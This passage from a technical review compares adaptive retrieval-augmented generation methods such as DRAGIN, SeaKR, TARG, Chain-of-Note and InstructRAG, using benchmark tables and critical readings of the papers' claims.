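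- **Attention from later tokens, aₘₐₓ(i).** When a transformer processes a token, it draws information from the tokens up to that point in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. DRAGIN takes the largest weight that any later token gives to tᵢ in the model's last layer.
- **Stopword filter, sᵢ.** This is 0 for common function words such as "the" and "of", and 1 for all other tokens.

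In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 2 was asked how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The model correctly named the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but gave the wrong capacity, writing that it "has a seating capacity of 4,250. Therefore, the answer is 4,250."

Suppose each number is a single token and the model was choosing among four numbers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. The next sentence repeats the number, so a token in that sentence might give the first "4,250" an attention weight of 0.6. The table compares the first "4,250" with two other words of equal entropy. All the values are invented.

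| Token | Entropy | Largest later attention | Stopword filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,250 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 |
| home | 1.28 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 |
| of | 1.28 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, only the number triggers a search. If the model had given all three tokens a probability of 0.4, FLARE would have treated them alike.

The attention factor depends on how much later tokens attend to a token, so the score cannot be computed when the model has just produced "4,250". DRAGIN therefore lets the model write ahead, up to a limit of 64 to 128 tokens depending on the dataset, and then looks back for a token that should have triggered a search. Any text the model generated after that token is wasted.

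### DRAGIN's query and the new continuation

DRAGIN builds the query from the earlier tokens in the question and answer that received the most attention from the token that triggered the search. It selects the top 25 or 35, depending on the model and dataset, and puts them back in their original order. In the arena example, this produced "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity".

The search returned a passage describing an arena with a capacity of 4,000, including 3,677 seats. The software cut the answer off just before "4,250" and built a new prompt from the question, the shortened answer and three passages. The model continued from "has a seating capacity of" and wrote 3,677. If a later token triggers another search, the new passages replace the old ones.

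FLARE failed on the same question. Its doubtful tokens were "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank", all in the first sentence, which was already correct. FLARE deleted them, leaving the query "The arena where the Maineiacs played their games is the Colisée", and the search returned nothing useful. This case is hand-picked, but deleting doubtful words is a general problem because rare names often have low probabilities and are also the words most useful for search.

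A model can still answer wrongly after a well-timed search with a good query. In one example, DRAGIN had to find the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. It correctly searched for the university first, and one of the three passages it retrieved was about the University of Kansas. Llama 2 7B still gave a wrong answer, which Su and colleagues attribute to its poor handling of long prompts.

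### Tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN on Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Vicuna 13B, an open model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users shared. These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods. The fourth dataset, IIRC, asks questions about texts that leave out some of the facts needed to answer. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama 2 13B, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses.

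| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.7 (0) | 22.3 (0) | 65.0 (0) | 16.8 (0) |
| Plain retrieval | 24.5 (1) | 26.3 (1) | 65.4 (1) | **19.6** (1) |
| Search at every sentence | 27.0 (3.1) | 26.7 (4.6) | 65.5 (4.9) | 17.1 (4.3) |
| FLARE | 22.4 (1.6) | 18.0 (3.4) | 65.5 (0.6) | 13.8 (5.5) |
| DRAGIN | **30.4** (2.6) | **31.4** (3.5) | **68.9** (4.8) | 18.5 (2.8) |

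DRAGIN did best on multi-hop questions, beating plain retrieval across the three models by 5.1 to 8.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 3.4 to 6.8 on HotpotQA. It had the highest exact match in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, three of them by less than a point, so the results do not support the researchers' claim of superior performance on all tasks. On IIRC with Llama 2 13B, plain retrieval scored 19.6% and DRAGIN 18.5%. On StrategyQA with Llama 2 7B, the model scored 65.9% without retrieval and 64.1% with DRAGIN, and plain retrieval also beat DRAGIN.

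DRAGIN also doesn't search less than plain retrieval. It averaged between 2.5 and 4.8 searches per question, depending on the model and dataset. On StrategyQA with Llama 2 13B, it searched almost as often as the system that searches at every sentence. FLARE made the most searches with Llama 2 13B on IIRC, at 5.5 per question, although Su and colleagues write that it made the fewest on every dataset.

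FLARE scored below plain retrieval in eleven of the twelve combinations, although it had beaten plain retrieval by 11.6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA with GPT-3.5. The smaller models may have drafted worse sentences to search with, or their probabilities may have been less informative. Su and colleagues also wrote their own version of FLARE, which could differ from the original in ways that affect its scores.

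Su and colleagues report that DRAGIN is not sensitive to its threshold, based on a table of Llama 2 13B scores that they label as HotpotQA. The scores almost certainly come from 2WikiMultihopQA. At a threshold of 0.6, the table gives an exact match of 0.304 and an F1 of 0.3931, which are identical to the paper's main results for 2WikiMultihopQA. The list of settings also gives 0.6 as the threshold for 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.2 for HotpotQA. If so, the finding still holds, but for 2WikiMultihopQA, where exact match stayed between 0.293 and 0.304 as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 1.

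### Timing matters less than the query

Su and colleagues ran separate experiments on when to search and what to search for. They tested timing on IIRC, giving every method the same query, the last complete sentence. With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN's trigger scored 18.7%, compared with 17.1% for searching at every sentence, 15.5% for searching at fixed intervals and 12.8% for FLARE's trigger. With Vicuna, DRAGIN's trigger scored 19.6% and the others scored about 10%.

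DRAGIN's trigger was therefore the best of the four ways of timing searches during the answer. Plain retrieval, which searches once before the answer begins, did better than all four on the same dataset, scoring 19.6% with Llama 2 13B and 21.7% with Vicuna.

The researchers compared queries on HotpotQA, using DRAGIN's trigger for every method. With Llama 2 13B, the attention-based query scored 31.4%, FLARE's query 26.2%, the previous sentence 25.5% and the full context 25.2%. Plain retrieval scored 26.3%, so DRAGIN's trigger improved on it only when combined with the attention-based query. The same was true with Vicuna, where the attention-based query scored 28.8%, plain retrieval 25.4% and the best of the other queries 22.5%.

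The advantage seems to shrink with a newer model. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) compares DRAGIN, FLARE and a simple entropy threshold on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same collection and retriever. The paper's reference system pauses to retrieve as it writes. It searches more often than the others, at 86 times per 1,000 tokens against 64 for DRAGIN and 71 for FLARE.

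| Exact match, % | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32.8 | 26.2 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 2.3 |
| Reference system | 69.2 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 9.2 |
| DRAGIN | 67.3 | 65.7 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 6.4 |
| FLARE | 65.9 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 6.8 |
| Entropy threshold | 64.2 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 8.7 |

In these tests, an uncertainty trigger was useful for saving time rather than improving accuracy. DRAGIN took about 30% less time than the reference system, but beat it only on 2WikiMultihopQA, by 0.3 points, and lost by 1.5 to 2 points on the other three datasets. The refinements to the basic idea are worthwhile, since DRAGIN beat FLARE on all four datasets and both beat the entropy threshold.

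Zhang and Pei also point out that these triggers act late. The search starts only after the model becomes uncertain, and the model must then wait for it to finish, typically for 100 to 500 milliseconds if the search goes to an outside service. They trained a small network to predict high entropy from the model's internal activity several tokens in advance, so that the search can run while the model keeps writing. Their system cut the time per answer to 5.2 seconds and scored within a point of the reference system on each dataset. It is less simple than the original idea because the network needs training, although the language model does not.

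### Hidden states and disagreement between answers

Researchers have tried many other signals, and a later comparison covered 35 adaptive methods. Many of these signals rely on the observation that a model's answers to the same question tend to vary more when it hasn't learned the answer. Some researchers now apply similar triggers to individual steps in a reasoning model's work.

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency by comparing hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes text, because a comparison of words can mistake two phrasings of one answer for different answers. SeaKR samples 20 continuations of the same prompt and takes the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each one. It then computes the determinant of the vectors' Gram matrix, which records how similar each pair is. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity c,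 the determinant is 1 − c². A similarity of 0.99 gives 0.02 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75, so a larger determinant means more disagreement. SeaKR searches when the determinant for all 20 vectors exceeds a threshold.

SeaKR uses the same uncertainty score to choose among the retrieved passages. When asked whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer, the model drafted a wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, and its high uncertainty triggered a search. The top-ranked passage mentioned him but not his birth. SeaKR tried each of three passages separately in the prompt and kept the second, which lowered the uncertainty most and contained the right date.

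With Llama 2 7B, SeaKR's exact match was 30.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 27.9% on HotpotQA, against 22.4% and 23.7% for DRAGIN. The trigger again explains little of the difference. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step and kept the rest of the method, its scores on samples of 500 questions fell by 2.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA (a net loss of 12 questions), 0.6 on HotpotQA (3 questions) and 0.2 on Natural Questions (1 question). Removing the choice among passages lowered scores more on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Replacing hidden states with a length-adjusted entropy throughout the method lowered scores by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, so a much simpler signal did nearly as well.

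Disagreement can also be measured from text alone. Rowen, the method that Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, describe, is meant to catch a model that repeats the same mistake every time in one language. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question after reasoning step by step.
2. It rewrites the question in six ways and answers each version in English.
3. It translates the six versions into Chinese and answers them again.
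4. It judges whether each English answer means the same as its Chinese counterpart. The share that agree is the consistency score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the software searches the web and the model revises its first answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

A second version compares the model's answers with those of a different model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and a hybrid adds the two versions' scores, with a weight on the second. With GPT-3.5, the hybrid raised the share of answers judged truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 47.9% to 59.3%. It also raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 61.4% to 75.6%. FLARE, on the same model, did slightly worse than no retrieval on both benchmarks.

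Rowen's trigger is less impressive than these gains suggest. Even with tuned settings, the hybrid detected hallucinations with an accuracy of only 59.0% on TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%, and 73.0% on StrategyQA. Rowen also needs many model calls to decide whether to search. One call produces all six rewrites, but if each of the six translations, 12 answers and six comparisons needs its own call, the language check alone takes 25.

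### TARG and the gap between the top two tokens

Wang and colleagues designed TARG to test uncertainty with much less computation. The model drafts 20 tokens without retrieved passages, and the software computes one uncertainty score from the draft. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system searches once before the model answers. Otherwise, the model answers without a search. Checking again during the answer was not worth the extra time on short questions. At one threshold, it raised the share of questions with a search from 6.2% to 88.2% and the time per question from about 4 seconds to 21, while exact match fell from 39.0% to 38.8%.

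They compared three scores. The first is the average entropy of the draft's tokens. The second is the average of exp(−g/3) over the draft, where g is the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) at each token. A gap of 6 contributes 0.14 and a gap of 1 contributes 0.72, so a smaller gap counts as more uncertainty. The third measures how often five sampled drafts differ at each position.

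Wang and colleagues recommend the gap over entropy. Newer instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one token, so their entropies are similar across questions and separate easy questions from hard ones less well. The best evidence is that, when questions were sorted by score, the model's accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as the gap-based score rose. The trend was weaker for entropy, particularly with Llama 3.1 8B.

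The main comparison is less convincing. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy score triggered a search for 52.4% of questions, and the system got 74.4% right. The gap score triggered a search for 0.1%, and the system got 83.8% right. But retrieval lowered accuracy in this setup, from 80.8% with no searches to 67.6% when the model always searched. Any signal that led to more searches would have looked worse, so a fair test would compare the two scores at the same search rate.

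Retrieval also cannot explain most of the gain over no retrieval, which must have come from something else in the procedure. Retrieving documents for 0.1% of questions can change at most 0.1% of the answers, yet accuracy rose by three percentage points. On NQ-Open, a set of real search-engine questions, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with retrieval for 0.8% of questions.

Wang and colleagues also counted the repaired and damaged answers among questions with a high gap-based score, as percentages of all questions in a development set:

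| | Qwen2.5 7B: repaired | Qwen2.5 7B: damaged | Llama 3.1 8B: repaired | Llama 3.1 8B: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| PopQA | 7.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

In five of the six cases, retrieval damaged more of the uncertain answers than it repaired. Passages easily sway an uncertain model, whether they help or mislead it. The model's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the search will find a good passage, and here the search often did not. Mallen and colleagues had found that passages help with PopQA's rare facts, but in this experiment always retrieving lowered both models' PopQA scores, which suggests that the index or retriever was weak. With a better search engine, retrieval could repair more of the uncertain answers than it damages, without any change to the trigger.

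TARG's threshold needs resetting for each kind of question. When the researchers used the best threshold from NQ-Open on TriviaQA and PopQA, exact match was 5.4 to 15.4 points lower than with a threshold chosen for each dataset. They recommend calibrating on about 100 examples. The method needs no training, but choosing the threshold that maximizes accuracy requires questions with known answers.

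### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

A single uncertainty score may also not show why the model is uncertain. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, distinguish two causes, using questions about football. A model may be unsure who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, because its training text hardly mentions the subject, or unsure who coaches Chelsea because its training text links the club with many coaches. They propose searching in the first case and having the model reason for longer in the second, so that it can list the candidates and pick the most recent.

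The distinction is useful, though the Chelsea example is not a good argument against searching. If the club has changed coach since the model was trained, reasoning will not produce the new name. Dey and colleagues have not yet tested the two-way rule. Their preliminary experiment used two existing uncertainty scores to trigger retrieval for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. Triggering retrieval this way improved on no retrieval by 4.7 to 5.9 points and on constant retrieval by 2.1 to 3.3. These results support uncertainty triggers in general, but not the separation of uncertainty into two kinds.

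### What a closed programming interface withholds

Anyone who downloads an open model can read all of these signals, but developers using a commercial model through its API can read only those the provider returns.

| Signal | Used by | What the software must read |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written token | FLARE | One probability per token |
| Gap between the top two tokens | TARG | Two probabilities per token |
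| Entropy | DRAGIN, TARG | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Attention | DRAGIN | Attention weights in the last layer |
| Hidden states | SeaKR | Vectors from a middle layer |
| Disagreement between answers | Rowen, TARG | Text only |

Interfaces to closed models don't expose attention weights or hidden states, so DRAGIN and SeaKR can't run on them in their original forms. Some do return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives. These probabilities are enough for FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues ran through OpenAI's interface. They also suffice for TARG's gap, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. Entropy can be estimated from a few alternatives per token but not computed exactly.

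Zhang and Pei measured how much worse their predictor of high entropy performs without access to the model's internals. They used AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The full predictor scored 0.81 and a version limited to output probabilities scored 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If a provider returns no probabilities, disagreement between sampled answers is the only one of these signals left, and the developer pays for every extra sample.

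## Always retrieving and having the model write notes on each passage

A developer who can read only the model's text can still change what the model writes before it answers. Some researchers think this approach is better even for developers with more access. They think retrieval does harm mainly because models read passages carelessly and copy a date or name without checking what it refers to. A system that searched for every question and read the results well would keep the answers that retrieval corrects, avoid most of the errors it introduces, and need no rule for when to search.

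The problems with triggers support this view. Self-RAG's model often failed to search for obscure facts it needed, and in TARG's tests, retrieval usually harmed more of the uncertain answers than it improved. A better trigger would prevent the skipped searches, but it would not help a model that has already received a misleading passage. However, reading takes time, and a model cannot extract an answer from five useless passages even if it reads them carefully.

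### One note per passage, then the answer

The best-known method of this kind comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*. The model receives the question and the passages, as in plain retrieval, but it writes a short reading note about each passage before it answers. If q is the question, D the set of k passages, n₁ to nₖ the notes and a the answer, the probability of the whole output is

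p(n₁ | q, D) × p(n₂ | q, D, n₁) × … × p(a | q, D, n₁, …, nₖ)

The model can therefore use the earlier notes when it writes each new one, and all of them when it writes the answer. Self-RAG instead grades each passage separately.

Suppose the retriever returns two passages for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", with the one about his son ranked first. The model might write this (the text is invented):

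> Passage 1 is about Robert Todd Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's eldest son, who was born on August 1, 1843. It does not give Abraham Lincoln's birth date. Passage 2 is a biography of Abraham Lincoln and gives his birth date as February 12, 1809. The answer is February 12, 1809.

To write the first note, the model has to state whose birthday August 1 is, which makes it harder to copy the date by mistake.

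The notes come in three types, depending on the passage:

- **The passage answers the question.** The model takes the answer from it, as above.
- **The passage gives only useful context.** The model combines it with parametric knowledge. If a passage mentions only that Lincoln died in April 1865 at the age of 56, he must have been born between April 1808 and April 1809. A model that remembers his birthday as February 12 can then work out the year.
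- **The passage is irrelevant.** If all of them are, the model answers from parametric knowledge or, if it doesn't know, writes "unknown".

One of the paper's examples is the question of when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. One passage describes Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games and another names the 1996 Games as the most recent in the country. The model without notes answered 2016. The model with notes wrote that the first passage does not mention whether the bid succeeded, and answered 1996.

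A model can answer correctly even when its notes are poor. In another example, the model was asked what language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. It correctly answered Malayalam, but it dated the award to 1965 in one note and to 1966 in the next without mentioning the difference. Yu and colleagues argue that notes help a model resolve contradictions, but their main tests score only the final answer.

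*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) splits a model's reasoning about conflicting evidence into three stages and uses fixed sets of labels, so researchers can score the early decisions separately. They can also supply the correct labels for one stage and see which scores change. A test like this could distinguish a model that misreads a passage from one that reads it correctly and then ignores its own note.

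### Teaching Llama 2 to take notes

Yu and colleagues sampled 10,000 training questions from Natural Questions and had an OpenAI model write the notes and answers, guided by instructions and examples of the three types. The model was ChatGPT according to the paper's first version and GPT-4 according to a later one. After people checked a small sample of its output, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the full set.

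The notes can be much longer than the answer. If five notes have 40 tokens each and the answer has four, the answer makes up only 2% of the text the model learns to predict. In early trials, weighting every token equally could make the answers worse and slow training. The researchers therefore computed the loss on the notes and answer together half the time, and on the answer alone the other half.

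Writing notes is also slow. The note-taking model took 12.02 seconds per question, about 20 times the 0.61 seconds for plain retrieval. The later version of the paper therefore adds hybrid training, in which one model learns both to write notes before answering and to answer directly. In use, it answers directly and takes 0.61 seconds again. Practice at writing notes is meant to improve the model's reading even when it no longer writes them. Without the notes, however, users lose a convenient way to check an answer.

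### Accuracy as the passages get worse

To measure how much notes protect against bad passages, Yu and colleagues varied the noise ratio, the share of passages in the prompt that do not contain the answer. With five passages, a noise ratio of 20% means that one is irrelevant. For each question, they went down the retriever's ranking and sorted passages into relevant and irrelevant until they had enough of each. The retriever had ranked the irrelevant passages highly, so they resembled real search errors.

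The table gives the average exact match on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same questions. The model without retrieval scored 50.31%.

| Noise ratio | Plain retrieval | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.93 | 67.65 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 62.96 | 65.74 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 61.19 | 63.26 | 2.07 |
| 60% | 58.96 | 61.16 | 2.20 |
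| 80% | 54.52 | 57.70 | 3.18 |
| 100% | 39.72 | 47.66 | 7.94 |

These scores are dated, but they show how much plain retrieval can depend on a single relevant passage. When one of the five passages was relevant, plain retrieval beat no retrieval by four points. When all five were irrelevant, accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

Notes helped most in that worst case. They recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to irrelevant passages, but the model still scored 2.65 points lower than the one that never searched. The remaining loss was 1.1 points on Natural Questions, the dataset that supplied the training notes, and about 3.5 points on the other two datasets. So even with notes, a rule that skipped these useless searches would have improved the answers.

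When all the passages were relevant, exact match rose with notes on all three datasets, although F1 on TriviaQA fell by 0.50 points. The average gain of 2.72 points is hard to explain as protection from noise, because there were no irrelevant passages. The note-taking model was trained on text written by a much stronger model, while the plain model was trained only on short answers to the same questions. Some of the gain may come from that richer training data, or from having more text in which to work out an answer.

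The noise tests also use only questions for which the retriever had found a relevant passage (2,086 of the 3,610 in Natural Questions). These questions are easier than average, since the model without retrieval answered 42.9% of them correctly, compared with 28.8% of the full set. On the full test sets, with ordinary search results, notes raised exact match by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 1.4 on TriviaQA and 2.8 on WebQuestions.

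Both models did better with passages drawn at random from Wikipedia than with irrelevant passages the retriever chose. This agrees with Amiraz and colleagues, who found that highly ranked wrong passages distract models most.

### Answering "unknown"

A model that lacks an answer and receives no useful passage should decline to answer. Yu and colleagues tested this on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about recent news that Llama 2's training data did not cover. Llama 2 could still answer some of them from older knowledge because the answers had not changed. The table divides the results into three groups. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and may include correct answers worded differently from the reference.

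| | Exact match, % | Declined, % | Other answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant search results, plain retrieval | 15.6 | 6.1 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant search results, with notes | 15.7 | 13.0 | 71.3 |
| Random passages, plain retrieval | 14.5 | 7.2 | 78.3 |
| Random passages, with notes | 15.5 | 17.7 | 66.8 |

The 10.5-point rise in the rate of declining to answer, reported in the paper's abstract, comes from the test with random passages. With irrelevant search results, which are closer to what a real system would return, the rise was 6.9 points.

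A model can raise its rate of declining by giving up on questions it could have answered, so the first column matters too. Exact match did not fall, which suggests that the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The improvement is real but modest. Even with notes, the model gave answers that did not match the reference on about 70% of the questions, although it had been trained to write "unknown" in this situation.

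### Filtering passages and training on bad ones

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) wanted passages to help the model when relevant and do no harm when irrelevant, without having it write notes. On two of five datasets, even the top Google result made Llama 2 13B's answers worse.

They began with a filter that needs no training of the language model. It works as follows:

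1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the passage and once without.
2. A small second model, with 407 million parameters, judges whether the passage entails the question and answer taken together, meaning that they must be true if the passage is.
3. If the probability of entailment is at least 0.5, the system keeps the answer written with the passage. Otherwise it uses the answer written without it.

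For example, the researchers asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model correctly answered Steve Burton without retrieval, but the search returned a passage about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who plays Cooper. That passage does not support any answer to the question, so the filter should fall back on the model's unaided answer. For multi-hop questions, the passages must also entail the answer to every intermediate question.

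With the filter, retrieval no longer hurt on any of the five datasets, but it also helped less where it had been useful. To find out why, the researchers inspected 25 cases from each dataset in which retrieval had led to a correct answer but the entailment score was low. In about half, the small model was wrong and the passage did entail the text. In at least a third of the others, the answer did not follow from the passage alone, partly because language models can combine a passage with what they already know.

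An entailment filter is therefore badly suited to passages that give only context. For example, the passage about Lincoln's age at death does not entail that he was born on February 12, 1809, so a strict filter would reject an answer that used it. Chain-of-Note's second type of note is meant for such passages.

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model on a mixture of good and bad passages. For each training example, they picked with equal probability the top search result, a low-ranked result or the top result for a different question. The correct output was the same whichever passage they picked, so the model had to learn when to use the passage and when to ignore it. They needed only 1,000 examples for Natural Questions and about 1,500 for each of two multi-hop datasets, for which GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps. Training took at most a few hours.

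The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% on Natural Questions with Google's top result. Llama 2 70B, prompted but not fine-tuned, scored at most 42.4%. Given random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval. It therefore came closer than Chain-of-Note to preventing retrieval from lowering accuracy, although random passages are an easier test than misleading search results.

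Including bad passages in the training data helped mainly in the extreme case where the test passages were random. There, the mixture raised average accuracy by 3.2 points compared with training on top results alone. The gain was only 0.4 points when the test passages were low-ranked and 0.2 when they were the top results, so a developer with a decent search engine would hardly notice the difference.

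The researchers also checked by hand 240 answers that a passage appeared to have made wrong. The passage had caused the error in 73% of them, so automatic scoring overstated the harm. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked results but in only 37% with random ones. Careless copying is therefore consistent with most of the harm from plausible passages, but it doesn't explain why an unrelated passage leads a model to a wrong answer that the passage doesn't contain.

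### Explanations that the model writes for itself

Chain-of-Note relies on a stronger model to write its training notes. *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) removes that requirement by giving the model the correct answer. Llama 3 8B received the answer along with a training question and the retrieved passages, and had to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. When at least one passage contained the answer, the explanation also contained it 98% of the time. Developers can then fine-tune the model on these explanations or put a few in the prompt as examples.

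The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning. Accuracy is by containment.

| | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.9 | 80.6 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 39.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8 | 76.3 | 60.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 |
| With example answers | 63.9 | 79.1 | 62.9 | 53.9 | 45.4 |
| With example explanations | 65.5 | 81.2 | 66.5 | 57.3 | 47.8 |

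Explanations beat plain retrieval on every dataset. On TriviaQA, where plain retrieval had lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, explanations raised it to slightly above the model's score without retrieval. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the ten retrieved passages contained the answer for only 40.7% of questions, explanations raised accuracy to just below the score without retrieval.

Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4, which scored 74.2% on TriviaQA without retrieval, 70.6% with plain retrieval and 74.6% with notes. When a strong model already knows most of the answers, searching and writing notes may raise accuracy by less than a point over not searching, and writing the notes takes extra computation. Always retrieving is much easier to justify for PopQA's rare facts, where retrieval more than doubled Llama 3 70B's accuracy.

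Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Training on explanations gave scores 1.1 to 9.1 points higher than training on bare answers. When they reran Yoran and colleagues' method on the same model, scores were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than with bare answers.

The scoring method exaggerates some of these gains because explanations are long, and a longer response is more likely to contain the reference answer. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning on explanations beat fine-tuning on bare answers by 9.1 points when a response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, but by 4.6 points when GPT-4o judged correctness.

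The experiments also raise doubts about why explanations help. If the benefit comes from learning to separate good passages from bad, explanations written without any passages should be much less useful. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking the model to explain the correct answer from its own knowledge:

| How the explanations were made | PopQA, fine-tuned | ASQA, fine-tuned | PopQA, examples only | ASQA, examples only |
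|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passages and the correct answer | 66.2 | 47.6 | 64.2 | 44.7 |
| Without the passages | 64.5 | 45.2 | 64.1 | 44.3 |
| Without the correct answer | 65.2 | 46.4 | 64.0 | 44.5 |
| From a template, by matching words | 59.6 | 46.3 | 60.0 | 41.4 |

Removing the passages lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.4 points with fine-tuning and by less than half a point when the explanations served only as examples. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from explaining an answer, whether or not the example explanations discuss passages. The template's poor results on PopQA show that the quality of the explanation still matters. The template marked any passage containing the answer's words as relevant, even when the passage was about something else.

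Chain-of-thought prompting also makes a model write before it answers, but it asks the model to reason step by step without assessing each passage. If a model that writes notes does better than one using plain retrieval, the improvement may come from the extra writing rather than from better reading of the passages. A fair test would compare the model that writes notes with one that reasons at similar length about the same passages.

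Including passages in the worked examples can make results worse. Yoran and colleagues found that Llama 2 relied too much on irrelevant passages when its prompt included such examples. Examples without passages scored more than two points higher on average, even when the model then had to answer using the top search result. Wei and colleagues also left passages out of their examples, but to save memory.

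### Do stronger models still need this training?

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether elaborate training to help models handle bad passages is still worthwhile as models improve. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the newer Llama 3 8B in several ways, then tested both with five ordinary search results per question. Some of the training methods differ only in which passage accompanies each question, while two others change the training loss.

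The first of these, RAAT, trains on a relevant passage and three kinds of bad one. It minimizes

L_max + w × (L_max − L_min)²

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest losses across the passages and w is a weight. The second term penalizes a model that does well with one passage and badly with another. IRM instead penalizes the variance of the loss across different retrieval conditions.

The table gives the average exact match on HotpotQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA.

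| Training method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 41.66 | **49.15** |
| Random choice from the search results | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| Passage that contains the answer, where found | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | **46.72** | 46.86 |

The results for the special losses support the researchers' claim of diminishing returns. With Llama 2, IRM scored about five points higher than training on the top search result, but with Llama 3 it scored more than two points lower. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra penalties hurt performance once a model is already robust.

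Their claim that the choice of training passage also matters less has weaker support. On TriviaQA, the best choice beat the passage with the answer by 7.4 points for Llama 2 and 2.5 for Llama 3. But averaged over all four datasets, the gap between the best and worst of the five choices grew from 2.3 points for Llama 2 to 3.3 for Llama 3. The simplest choice, the top search result, was the best of the five for both models.

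Training on mixed passages looks unnecessary in this comparison, but the comparison did not include cases where every passage is irrelevant, which is where Yoran and colleagues found such training most useful. A system that often searches collections that don't contain the answer might still benefit from it.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to better calibration. Before any of this training, Llama 2's average confidence on HotpotQA was higher for wrong answers (95.8%) than for right ones (93.8%), while Llama 3's was higher for right answers (97.5%) than for wrong ones (91.3%). A model that is more confident when it is right may be better at resisting a misleading passage without special training.

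None of these experiments tested reading notes, so they do not show that notes are no longer useful. Notes might be redundant in reasoning models, which already write at length before answering and can compare passages as they do. But these models can still skip a passage in their reasoning, and requiring a note on each passage prevents that.

The closest recent test is *EviNote-RAG* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B to write notes on the evidence that supports an answer. The model can search up to five times per question. On HotpotQA, it clearly outperformed both plain retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which was not in its training data, its F1 was 0.536, 91% higher than Search-R1's. Search-R1 learns to search by reinforcement learning but has no separate note-taking step. This result suggests that notes can still help a model that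 has learned to search and reason, at least at this size. However, the comparison is between two complete systems, so the notes may not account for all of the gain.

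## Leaving the decision to a separate model

Writing notes adds computation for the main model on every question. A second, much smaller model can make some of the decisions by sorting questions before the search or checking passages after it. Most of the models researchers have tried for this have fewer than a billion parameters, so they add little computation per answer.

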